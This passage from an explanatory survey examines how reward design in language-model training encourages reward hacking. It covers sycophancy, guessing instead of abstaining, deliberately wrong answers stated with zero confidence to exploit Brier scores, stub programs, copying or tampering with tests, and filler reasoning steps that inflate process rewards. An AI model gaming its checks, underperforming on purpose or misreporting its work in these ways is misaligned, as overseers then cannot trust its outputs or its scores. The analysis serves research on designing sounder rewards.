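Research on sycophancy mostly supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues describe sycophancy as exploiting a feature that happened to correlate with high reward in the training data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found sycophancy in reward models with continuous scores, so it doesn't depend on coarse votes. Williams and colleagues blame imperfect feedback for the manipulation they observed. OpenAI's remedies also fit this explanation, since it removed the reward that favoured goblins and, after the GPT-4o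 incident, planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Granularity still matters for votes in one respect, because a single vote cannot record that an answer was pleasant but wrong, whereas separate scores for agreeableness and correctness could. But someone would have to judge correctness, and users often can't. In the booking task, a user who rated honesty separately would still have given the false confirmation a full score for honesty.

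OpenAI does not report how much a creature word raised the score, so it is unclear whether rounding the scores would have reduced the goblin metaphors.

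## Right-or-wrong grading and the incentive to guess

When a question has a known answer, a verifier can check whether a response is correct, which users who vote on ChatGPT's answers often can't do. Trainers usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. "I don't know" then earns the same reward as a wrong answer, so a policy loses nothing by guessing, even if the verifier never makes a mistake.

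In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this incentive to explain why language models keep hallucinating, or confidently stating falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

### Why guessing scores higher

Suppose the policy's best answer is correct with probability p. Answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, whatever the policy believes about the answer. If two models know the same facts but only one abstains when unsure, the one that guesses scores higher.

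Most trainers would rather a model admit it doesn't know than give a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer has a true value of 1, admitting ignorance 0, and a wrong answer −3. If the model has a 25% chance of being right, guessing raises its average reward from 0 to 0.25 but lowers the average true value from 0 to −2. Guessing is then reward hacking, even though the verifier grades every answer correctly.

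### Penalties that set a confidence threshold

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. With a penalty of L, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty must therefore be

L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. A policy that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 from answering, and one that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, apparently by mistake, since 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

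*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, points out that trainers can get the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining. Rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer become 1, 0 and −3 after subtracting 0.75 and dividing by 0.25. GRPO removes any such shift or change of scale, so the two reward schemes would produce the same updates.

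Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a hard question: one correct, five wrong and two that say "I don't know".

| Response | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty of 3 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (one) | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.68 |
| Wrong (five) | 0 | −0.38 | −3 | −0.76 |
| "I don't know" (two) | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +1.07 |

Suppose a model makes six guesses and only one happens to be correct. Right-or-wrong grading makes the model less likely to abstain in future, because the lucky guess is rewarded. If wrong answers are also penalized, the model becomes more likely to abstain, because the penalties for the five wrong guesses together outweigh the reward for the correct one.

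Several research groups have trained models with three-valued rewards like this. *TruthRL* (2025) uses +1, 0 and −1, and *TIAR* (2026) notes that these values fix the threshold at 50% for every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) lets trainers choose the penalty, and suggests 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 100, a policy should answer only if it is about 99% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining directly trades accuracy against hallucination.

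A two-valued reward can also discourage guessing if it gives abstentions the same score as correct answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. After this training, the model Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual test and 27.5% in a science test, mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. But a policy could earn full marks by answering "I don't know" to everything. A moderate KL penalty prevented this, because the model could stay closer to its original behavior by still giving the answers it was already confident about.

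### When abstention spreads too far

The threshold formula assumes that the policy decides each question separately, with an accurate estimate of its chance of answering correctly. In training, the policy uses the same weights for every question, and "I don't know" is the same reply each time. Reinforcing that reply on a hard question can therefore make it more likely on an easy one.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this on 7,473 school-level mathematics problems. In one run with a threshold of 75%, the policy kept answering because its accuracy on the problems it answered rose past 75% within 40 training steps. With a threshold of 90%, that accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in another, and the policy abstained even on problems it had always solved before. With low penalties, however, it still answered most problems whose initial success rate was below the threshold. The penalty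 influenced how often the policy abstained overall, but the policy did not choose which problems to answer as the formula would.

*KARL* (2026) describes how abstention can stop learning. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer favours abstaining. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", the rewards are identical and GRPO has no learning signal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) calls its analysis of such collapses a "dynamical caveat" to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

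This collapse isn't an exploit, because "I don't know" earns the 0 that the trainers intended. The policy settles on that response before it has learned to earn more by answering. Conversely, if a policy never says "I don't know", every response in a group of wrong answers gets −3, so the penalty provides no training signal.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a policy can always answer and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this by subtracting a Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence,

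reward = y − (q − y)²

A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one given with 90% confidence earns −0.81. To see why honesty is the best strategy, take the average over an answer that is correct with probability p:

average reward = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. With a 60% chance of being right, a policy earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60% confidence and only 0.20 if it reports 100%. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which grows with p, so the policy should also give the answer most likely to be correct.

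Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They trained another on mathematics. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

| Training and test | Accuracy: untrained / right-or-wrong / with Brier term | Calibration error: untrained / right-or-wrong / with Brier term |
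|---|---|---|
| Trained on paragraphs, tested on the same task | 39.7% / 63.0% / 62.1% | 0.53 / 0.37 / 0.03 |
| Trained on paragraphs, tested on six other datasets | 53.3% / 53.9% / 56.2% | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.21 |
| Trained on mathematics, tested on mathematics | 56.1% / 72.9% / 72.7% | 0.39 / 0.26 / 0.10 |
| Trained on mathematics, tested on five other datasets | 47.8% / 52.5% / 50.9% | 0.45 / 0.49 / 0.25 |

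The Brier term greatly reduced the calibration error on the training tasks, with little or no loss of accuracy. On the paragraph task, right-or-wrong training gave 63% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model would get by claiming almost complete certainty every time. However, that model had never practised stating its confidence, so part of the difference may come from practice rather than the incentive.

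A model that is right 62% of the time can achieve a low calibration error by giving every answer 62% confidence, which doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. On the paragraph task, the rate was 69% with the Brier term and 50%, no better than chance, without it. In mathematics it was 67%, while a separate classifier trained to judge the answers reached 78%. The classifier is a second large model, so it takes more compute to train and use. Outside the training task, errors of 0.21 and 0.25 are still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

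*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how rewards of this kind relate to the threshold penalties. Suppose a trainer draws the threshold t at random with density 2(1 − t), so low thresholds are more common. A policy that states confidence q answers when t is below q and otherwise abstains. Averaged over t, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², which is Damani and colleagues' reward. The trainer doesn't have to pick one threshold, and a user can apply whatever threshold suits the question.

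### Gaming the confidence score

The Brier score on its own is easy to exploit. A policy that gives a deliberately wrong answer and states 0% confidence gets the maximum score of 0, because its forecast is perfect. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, averages −0.24. The reward for correctness has to be large enough to make the honest attempt score higher.

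If the Brier term has weight k, an honest attempt earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. At k = 1, this is positive for every p above zero. At k = 2, it is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the policy does better by failing on purpose. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the break-even point is about 65%, because the logarithmic penalty for confident errors has no limit.

Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives its accuracy on their version of the task with missing paragraphs.

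| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the formula predicts, the relative drop in accuracy was largest on the hard questions, where an honest attempt earns the least reward. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That reply would not mislead users, but they would lose the correct answers the model could have given.

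The exploit appeared in only some of the settings where it was available. Doubling the Brier term reduced accuracy to almost zero on one mathematics dataset but made hardly any difference on another, even on hard problems that the model solved only about a third of the time. Tan and colleagues do not establish when training leads to the exploit.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* makes a slightly stricter recommendation, that correctness should have more weight than calibration. One possible reason is that with equal weights, the average reward is p², where p is the chance of success, and this is almost flat near zero. Raising p from 1% to 5% adds only 0.0024, so a policy gets little reward for starting to learn a hard problem. If correctness counts double, the same improvement adds about 0.042.

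### Losing information without exploitation

A pass mark can also hold a policy back without encouraging any bad behaviour. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to draw a box around an object. Its reward was the area shared by the drawn box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If the correct box is 100 pixels square and the model draws one of the same size 25 pixels too far to the right, the reward is 7,500/12,500 = 0.6. If the box is 5 pixels off, the reward is about 0.90.

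With a pass mark of 0.5, a rough box and a precise one both earn 1. Ramasubramanian and colleagues report that a policy trained with such a cut-off can do well at the chosen level and remain poor at higher ones, because the reward no longer distinguishes the two boxes. This is not gaming the reward, since the rough box meets the stated condition and the policy gains nothing by making a precise box worse.

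When questions are graded right or wrong, a policy can gain reward by guessing instead of abstaining, which is the behaviour the trainer wants to avoid. When rough and precise boxes earn the same reward, a policy gains nothing by switching to rough ones, unless aiming for precision makes it miss the object more often, as with the ambitious but unreliable method in the earlier pass-mark example.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues' remedy uses every threshold τ between 0 and 1 and maximises the average of

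log P(reward > τ)

The logarithm gives extra weight to levels the policy rarely reaches. With 16 sampled boxes per image, this method beat GRPO with 1,024, although both used the same continuous reward. The finer score preserved the information, but performance also depended on how the algorithm used it.

### How much of hallucination comes from grading?

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to imitate text, produces errors even if the text contains none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They use grading to explain why later training doesn't replace these errors with "I don't know", not how the errors arise.

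Some errors come from a model's limited ability more than from missing facts or a failure to admit ignorance. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, counts letters reliably, so for this question using a more capable model was a better remedy than abstaining.

There is less evidence on how much grading contributes. Kalai and colleagues support their explanation with a proof about scoring and a survey of benchmarks, but they did not train the same model under different grading schemes. Damani and colleagues provide more direct evidence. On datasets outside the training task, right-or-wrong training raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46 in one case and from 0.45 to 0.49 in the other, so most of the overconfidence was present before that training.

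The incentive is also weak where a guess almost never succeeds. If a policy guesses birthdays at random, a GRPO group of eight guesses contains a correct one only about 2% of the time. In the other groups, guesses and abstentions all earn 0, so training favours neither. For facts like these, right-or-wrong training probably preserves an existing habit of guessing more than it strengthens it.

A developer who uses benchmark accuracy to choose which model to release may pass over one trained to abstain. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for it, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a falsehood. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still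 has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstains more often and makes far fewer errors.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also correct ones, so a developer who compared models by accuracy would reject it. Better models won't remove the conflict completely, because some questions have no answer a model could find, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes.

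Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini under this scoring. The scheme still treats every error as equally serious, and it suits single factual questions better than a long biography, which might contain one false date or many.

Damani and colleagues' method conflicts less with existing benchmarks, because the model always gives its best answer and states its confidence separately. On the paragraph task, their model would have scored 62.1% on a benchmark that ignores confidence, against 63.0% for the model trained only for correctness. The developer would have received no credit for the model's calibration.

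## Program tests: full marks, pass rates and partial credit

When a verifier runs code against several tests, trainers must decide how to reward a program that passes only some of them. The usual reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A pass-rate reward is the share of tests passed. A staged reward gives fixed amounts of credit for partial success, such as running without a crash.

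*Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write in programming languages with little training data. One of its example problems asks for a program that reads a number N and prints "True" if N is not prime and "False" if N is prime. The problem's tests expect "False" for 2 and "True" for 10. The table shows the reward each of five programs would get if these were the only tests. The staged reward, which the researchers tried, gives 0.2 to a program that produces wrong output without crashing.

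| Program | All tests | Pass rate | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for a divisor and prints the right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prints whether N is greater than 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always prints "True" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Searches for a divisor but swaps "True" and "False" | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Searches for a divisor but crashes while reading N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that checks whether N is greater than 2 gives the wrong answer for every odd prime, but it earns full marks under all three rewards. The program with the swapped words needs only one small correction, yet its pass rate is zero, while a program that ignores its input gets half marks.

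### When every program fails

If no program in a GRPO group passes every test, they all get an all-tests reward of 0, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. On hard problems, most groups have no passing program. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues sampled about 172,000 Fortran programs from the Qwen 3 4B model, and only 158 (0.09%) passed their tests. At that rate, if every problem were equally hard, about 97% of groups of 32 programs would have no passing program.

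Even so, training on the all-tests reward raised the model's success rate on a separate set of Fortran problems from about zero to 15%. The researchers had put advice on Fortran in the training prompt to get a few early successes, and those were enough for the model to start learning.

### When a stub pays

Partial credit gives the policy something to learn from when every program fails. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tested their staged reward by training the same model to write Lua. Average partial credit rose faster than average full credit. The model often announced a "draft" answer and submitted a stub that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

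To see when a stub pays, suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability p and crashes with probability c. Otherwise it runs and gives wrong output. Its average reward is

p + 0.2(1 − p − c) = 0.2 + 0.8p − 0.2c

A stub never crashes, so it earns 0.2 every time (assuming its fixed string is never the right answer). It therefore earns more than the honest attempt when 0.8p is less than 0.2c, or

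p < c/4

If 40% of honest attempts crash, for example, the stub gets a higher average reward whenever fewer than 10% of them succeed. With a 5% success rate, an honest attempt gets 0.16 on average. If the model cannot solve a problem at all, the stub is the better choice whenever an honest attempt might crash.

Smaller partial credit reduces the incentive to write stubs. If wrong output earns b instead of 0.2, the condition becomes p < bc/(1 − b). With b at 0.05 and a 40% crash rate, a stub earns more only when fewer than about 2% of attempts succeed. But any positive b leaves some incentive, and it is strongest where success is rare, which is where trainers most want partial credit. With credit at 0.2, the Fortran model, which had a 0.09% success rate, would have earned more from stubs if more than 0.36% of its programs crashed. Its programs very probably crashed far more often than that,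 since a judging model found syntax errors in 55% of the same model's OCaml programs.

Two Lua runs with partial credit solved 13.3% and 15.6% of 105 held-out problems, compared with 24.8% for a run with the all-tests reward. On a separate benchmark they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, against 23.0%. The benchmark gap is weaker evidence, because two other all-tests runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%. The large drop on the held-out problems suggests that the model also wrote stubs for problems it could otherwise have solved. A group of only stubs also gives no learning signal.

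Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had also tried rewarding any program that ran without errors, but models were likely to learn to submit empty programs. They tried rewarding programs that passed the tests shown in the prompt, without checking the others, but models were likely to learn to copy the expected answers into the code. The researchers went back to the all-tests reward.

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) uses a more generous staged reward. It gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything, then adds up to 0.4 for the share of tests passed. Sijwali and Saha wanted to help programs that compute an answer but never print it, because about a quarter of the failures in their benchmark produced no output. But a stub that prints anything now earns at least 0.6. Suppose an honest attempt passes every test with probability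 p, crashes after parsing correctly with probability c, and otherwise prints output that fails every test. Its average reward is 0.6 + 0.4p − 0.4c, so the stub earns more whenever p < c. A weak model meets this condition much more easily than p < c/4.

Sijwali and Saha do not report stubs. Their pilot used 20 prompts per model, and the best model passed at least one test on only one of them. There was no comparison run using the all-tests reward, so it is unclear from this result whether the partial credit helped.

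### Pass rates in controlled comparisons

A pass-rate reward seems harder to exploit, because a program has to get some answers right to earn anything. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared it with the all-tests reward, keeping everything else the same. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 Python contest problems, with 16 sampled programs per problem and no KL penalty. They trained one of the models with both GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each reward with the average of the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation.

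The table gives results on 403 new problems. The one-attempt columns show how often a single program passes every test, and the 16-attempt columns show how often at least one of the 16 programs does.

| Model and algorithm | One attempt: all-tests reward | One attempt: pass-rate reward | 16 attempts: all-tests reward | 16 attempts: pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
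| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, the pass-rate reward put the DeepSeek model ahead early in training, but the lead disappeared. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the differences between partly successful programs when few programs fully succeed.

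It is safer to conclude that the pass-rate reward did not help than that it did harm. Models trained with it scored lower over 16 attempts in all four comparisons, but the gaps are small. With GRPO, the DeepSeek model solved 15 test problems only after all-tests training and 8 only after pass-rate training. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

Two refinements did not help reliably either. Giving harder tests more weight yielded 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with 16. Using the pass rate for the first third of training and the all-tests reward afterward yielded 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the all-tests reward throughout.

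### Why more feedback did not help

The pass-rate reward did produce more varied scores. Of the groups whose programs did not all earn the same reward, 77.5% had at least three different scores. Li and colleagues therefore looked at which programs those scores reinforced.

One problem asks for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries in the original grid, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the entries together, then divided by each one in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before the numbers became so large that it ran out of time. Another program used a more promising method but contained a logical error, and it passed fewer tests.

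Suppose a GRPO group contains the slow program and three programs with fixable errors, which pass 40%, 30% and 10% of the tests. The slow program gets an advantage of about +1.6, and the other three get −0.04, −0.4 and −1.1. The update therefore shifts the model toward the slow program's approach, which is a dead end, and away from the more promising method used by the other three.

To measure this effect, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which no program in the group passed every test. For each, they obtained a correct solution from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They made one small update to the model using the group's pass rates as rewards, and checked whether the correct solution had become more probable. On average, its probability barely changed. Updates from individual programs moved it up or down, and these effects tended to cancel within a group. When they added a correct program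 to the group, the probability rose clearly under either reward.

They also used DeepSeek-R1 to sort the failed programs into those that needed a small repair and those that took an unsuitable approach. Of the 392 problems, 318 had failed programs of both kinds. In 36.5% of those 318, the highest pass rate among the unsuitable programs exceeded the highest among the repairable ones. On 57.4% of all 392 problems, at least one unsuitable program got a positive advantage while a repairable one got a negative advantage.

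The 57.4% figure depends heavily on the judge and the prompt. It fell to 41.9% when the researchers stopped showing DeepSeek-R1 the pass rates, and to between 21.5% and 26.6% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The 36.5% figure varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4% across all the judges and prompts. The update test tracks only one correct solution per problem, so it could miss cases where training made a different correct solution more likely.

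Conflicting updates can explain why the pass-rate reward gained so little from groups with no full success. They cannot by themselves explain why it would do worse than the all-tests reward, which gains nothing from those groups. That loss could come from groups that contain a correct program. If a correct program is added to the four in the example, the all-tests reward gives that program an advantage of +2 and the slow program −0.5. The pass-rate reward gives them +1.4 and +0.9, so it still reinforces the slow program.

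### Programs fitted to the tests

The all-tests reward has its own blind spot, because it can't distinguish a general solution from a program that happens to suit the tests. How often wrong programs get through depends on how many tests there are. If a program is wrong on a share f of possible inputs, its chance of passing T randomly chosen tests is

(1 − f)^T

A program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 36% chance of passing all of 20 random tests, but only a 0.6% chance of passing all of 100. Under a pass-rate reward, the same program averages 0.95 however many tests there are. Adding tests therefore makes an all-tests reward stricter, but only makes the pass rate a more precise estimate of the same partial success.

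Real tests are rarely a random sample of inputs, and a policy can learn which shortcuts pass them. In Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' trial, models took the most direct shortcut by copying the visible tests into their code. Hiding the tests prevents copying, but a rule such as "N is greater than 2" can still pass them.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could tamper with the tests instead of solving the task, though nothing in the prompt suggested this. On hard problems, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time, all ten runs without safeguards ended in reward hacking. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, six of the ten did. Honest attempts receive more reward on easier problems, so the model gains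 less by tampering. Rewarding the model in proportion to the tests it passed delayed the hacking only slightly, and the delay was not statistically significant.

### Errors that slow training and errors that reverse it

Tests can fail correct programs as well as pass wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model both errors with a single number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

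The true-positive rate is the share of correct programs that pass, and the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect programs that pass. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that passes programs at random has a J of 0. J is negative if incorrect programs pass more often than correct ones. This could happen if the expected outputs came from a faulty reference solution, so that programs repeating its mistake passed and correct ones failed.

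Correct programs earn the true-positive rate on average and incorrect ones earn the false-positive rate. In a large GRPO group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantage of correct programs therefore exceeds that of incorrect ones by J/σ. If w is the share of incorrect programs, Rad and colleagues' simplest version of the model gives

rate of change of w = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

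where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive (as long as w is between 0 and 1), so the sign of J decides whether incorrect programs become rarer or more common.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipping the test verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training and 20.8% after two passes through the data with unaltered verdicts. The table shows one setting for each sign of J. The advantages are calculated for a large group in which half the programs are correct.

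| Correct programs that pass | Incorrect programs that pass | J | Advantage of correct programs | Advantage of incorrect programs | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | +0.70 | −0.70 | 18.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.16% |

The model improved when J was 0.7, despite many wrong verdicts, and hardly changed when J was 0. When J was only −0.1, it lost almost all its ability to solve the problems, because training kept moving it in the wrong direction.

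In the model, as long as J is positive, its size affects only how fast training goes. Ignoring changes in σ, training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier, but incorrect programs still eventually disappear. The experiments are consistent with this but too short to confirm it, since the runs with noisier verdicts were still behind when training stopped.

The type of error also affected the speed. With J at 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when the verifier failed 70% of correct programs and never passed an incorrect one. It reached 14.6% when the verifier passed every correct program and 70% of incorrect ones. The formula can account for this difference, because when few programs are correct, passing most of the incorrect ones increases σ and so reduces J/σ. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is about 1.6 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. The gap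 is smaller in groups of eight, the size Rad and colleagues used.

The most doubtful assumption is that grading errors are random. In the experiments, an incorrect program that passed once could fail the next time, so the policy had no consistent error to exploit. A real test suite usually gives the same program the same result every time.

Suppose 90% of correct programs pass a set of tests, the rest fail because they are too slow, and 5% of incorrect programs pass. J is 0.85, so the model predicts fast improvement. But suppose all the incorrect programs that pass use the same shortcut, such as checking whether N is greater than 2, and the shortcut always passes. Training removes the other incorrect programs and reinforces the shortcut. Once the shortcut is the only incorrect program left, the false-positive rate is 100% and J has fallen to −0.1, so training starts to replace correct programs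 with the shortcut. Rad and colleagues' equation allows the error rates to change during training, but their experiments kept the rates fixed, so they did not test this case.

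## Rewards for each reasoning step

A verifier that checks only the final result gives full marks to any right answer, even if the model simplified 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. A process reward model scores each step, so it can penalize an invalid one. Policies trained on such scores have still learned to pad solutions with empty steps, to pack a whole solution into one step, and to stop before attempting the problem. Some of these failures come from how trainers combined the step scores, and others come from what the scorer measured.

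### The case for feedback on steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on final answers alone. On school-level problems, answer feedback produced about as many right answers as step feedback and needed fewer labels. But they needed either step feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it to get sound reasoning behind those answers. Their best method cut the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

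Step feedback also locates errors. If a 20-step solution goes wrong at step 14, a step label identifies the error at once. With an outcome reward, GRPO gives all 20 steps the same negative advantage, including the 13 good ones, and training needs many more samples to isolate the faulty step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and human annotators labelled about 800,000 steps for the paper. When a reward model trained on such labels chose among many sampled solutions, it picked a correct one for 78% of a set of competition problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers.

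Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea beyond mathematics in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. For long answers to factual questions, they scored relevance for each short segment, factual accuracy for each sentence and completeness for the whole answer. Reinforcement learning on these rewards produced better answers than training on a single preference score. Their method also scored each criterion separately, as rubrics do, so the gain did not come only from more frequent rewards.

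Lightman and colleagues used step scores only to choose among finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to produce solutions that get higher scores, so it matters how trainers combine the step scores.

### Adding up the scores

Suppose a process reward model gives the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The scores add up to 2.9, average 0.725 and have a minimum of 0.2. The policy then appends ten filler steps, such as "Let us look at the result again", and each scores 0.95. The sum rises to 12.4 and the average to about 0.89, even though the mistake in the third step is still there. The minimum stays at 0.2.

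Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with its *return*, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the response. The wrong third step has a return of 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 without the filler and 10.6 with it.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on math problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and each step also earned its score from a process reward model. Six filler steps scoring 0.95 each would therefore earn 5.7, more than the reward for a correct answer.

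The policy quickly learned to exploit this. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it produced a string of short steps such as "Understand pattern." (scored 0.98) and "Find known numbers." (0.97), followed by single words and an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The response earned a return of 146.42.

The high scores for the early filler were roughly consistent with the labelling method. To label steps without human annotators, Gao, Xu and colleagues had another model complete each partial solution eight times, and they labelled the latest step correct if any of the eight completions reached the right answer. A filler step barely changes the chance of reaching that answer, so it tends to get the same label as the step before. The test is also lenient, because a step that lowers each completion's chance of success to 25% still has a probability of 1 − 0.75⁸, or about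 90%, of being labelled correct.

### The Clip and Delta rules

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two ways to keep the total within bounds. The Clip rule subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

reward for step k = min(score of step k − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, the four steps in the example earn 0, 0, −0.7 and 0. Each filler step earns 0, so adding filler doesn't increase the total reward.

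The threshold η has to be chosen carefully. If η is 0.97, every step in the example receives a penalty, and the policy can reduce its total penalty by writing fewer steps. If η is 0.1, even the wrong step receives no penalty.

The Delta rule subtracts the next step's score from each step's score:

reward for step k = score of step k − score of step k + 1

The last step earns nothing from the process reward model, because the reward for a right answer already covers it, and the step before it keeps its whole score. In a solution with K steps, the process rewards therefore add up to

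(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (s₍K−2₎ − s₍K−1₎) + s₍K−1₎ = s₁

Every score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total in the example is 0.9 whether the policy adds ten filler steps or a thousand.

The total no longer depends on the third step either, but that step still affects training through the returns. When we add the rewards from step k onward, the same cancellation leaves only the score of step k. The wrong step's return falls to 0.2 plus whatever the final answer earns, and nothing written later can raise its process score. Delta can still favor filler. Where a hard but necessary step would score 0.7 and an empty one 0.95, the empty step has the higher return unless it makes a right answer less likely.

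The table gives each trained model's accuracy on MATH when it always picks the most likely next token. All the runs that used step scores also rewarded right answers.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Right answer only | 30.6% |
| With raw step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| With normalised step scores, after two passes | 29.7% |
| With normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.4% |
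| With Clip | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Clip and Delta clearly prevented the collapse. The benefit of adding the step scores is less certain, since the best result beat right-answer training by 0.9 points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems. But when Gao, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models, adding the step scores with both rules improved nearly every measure.

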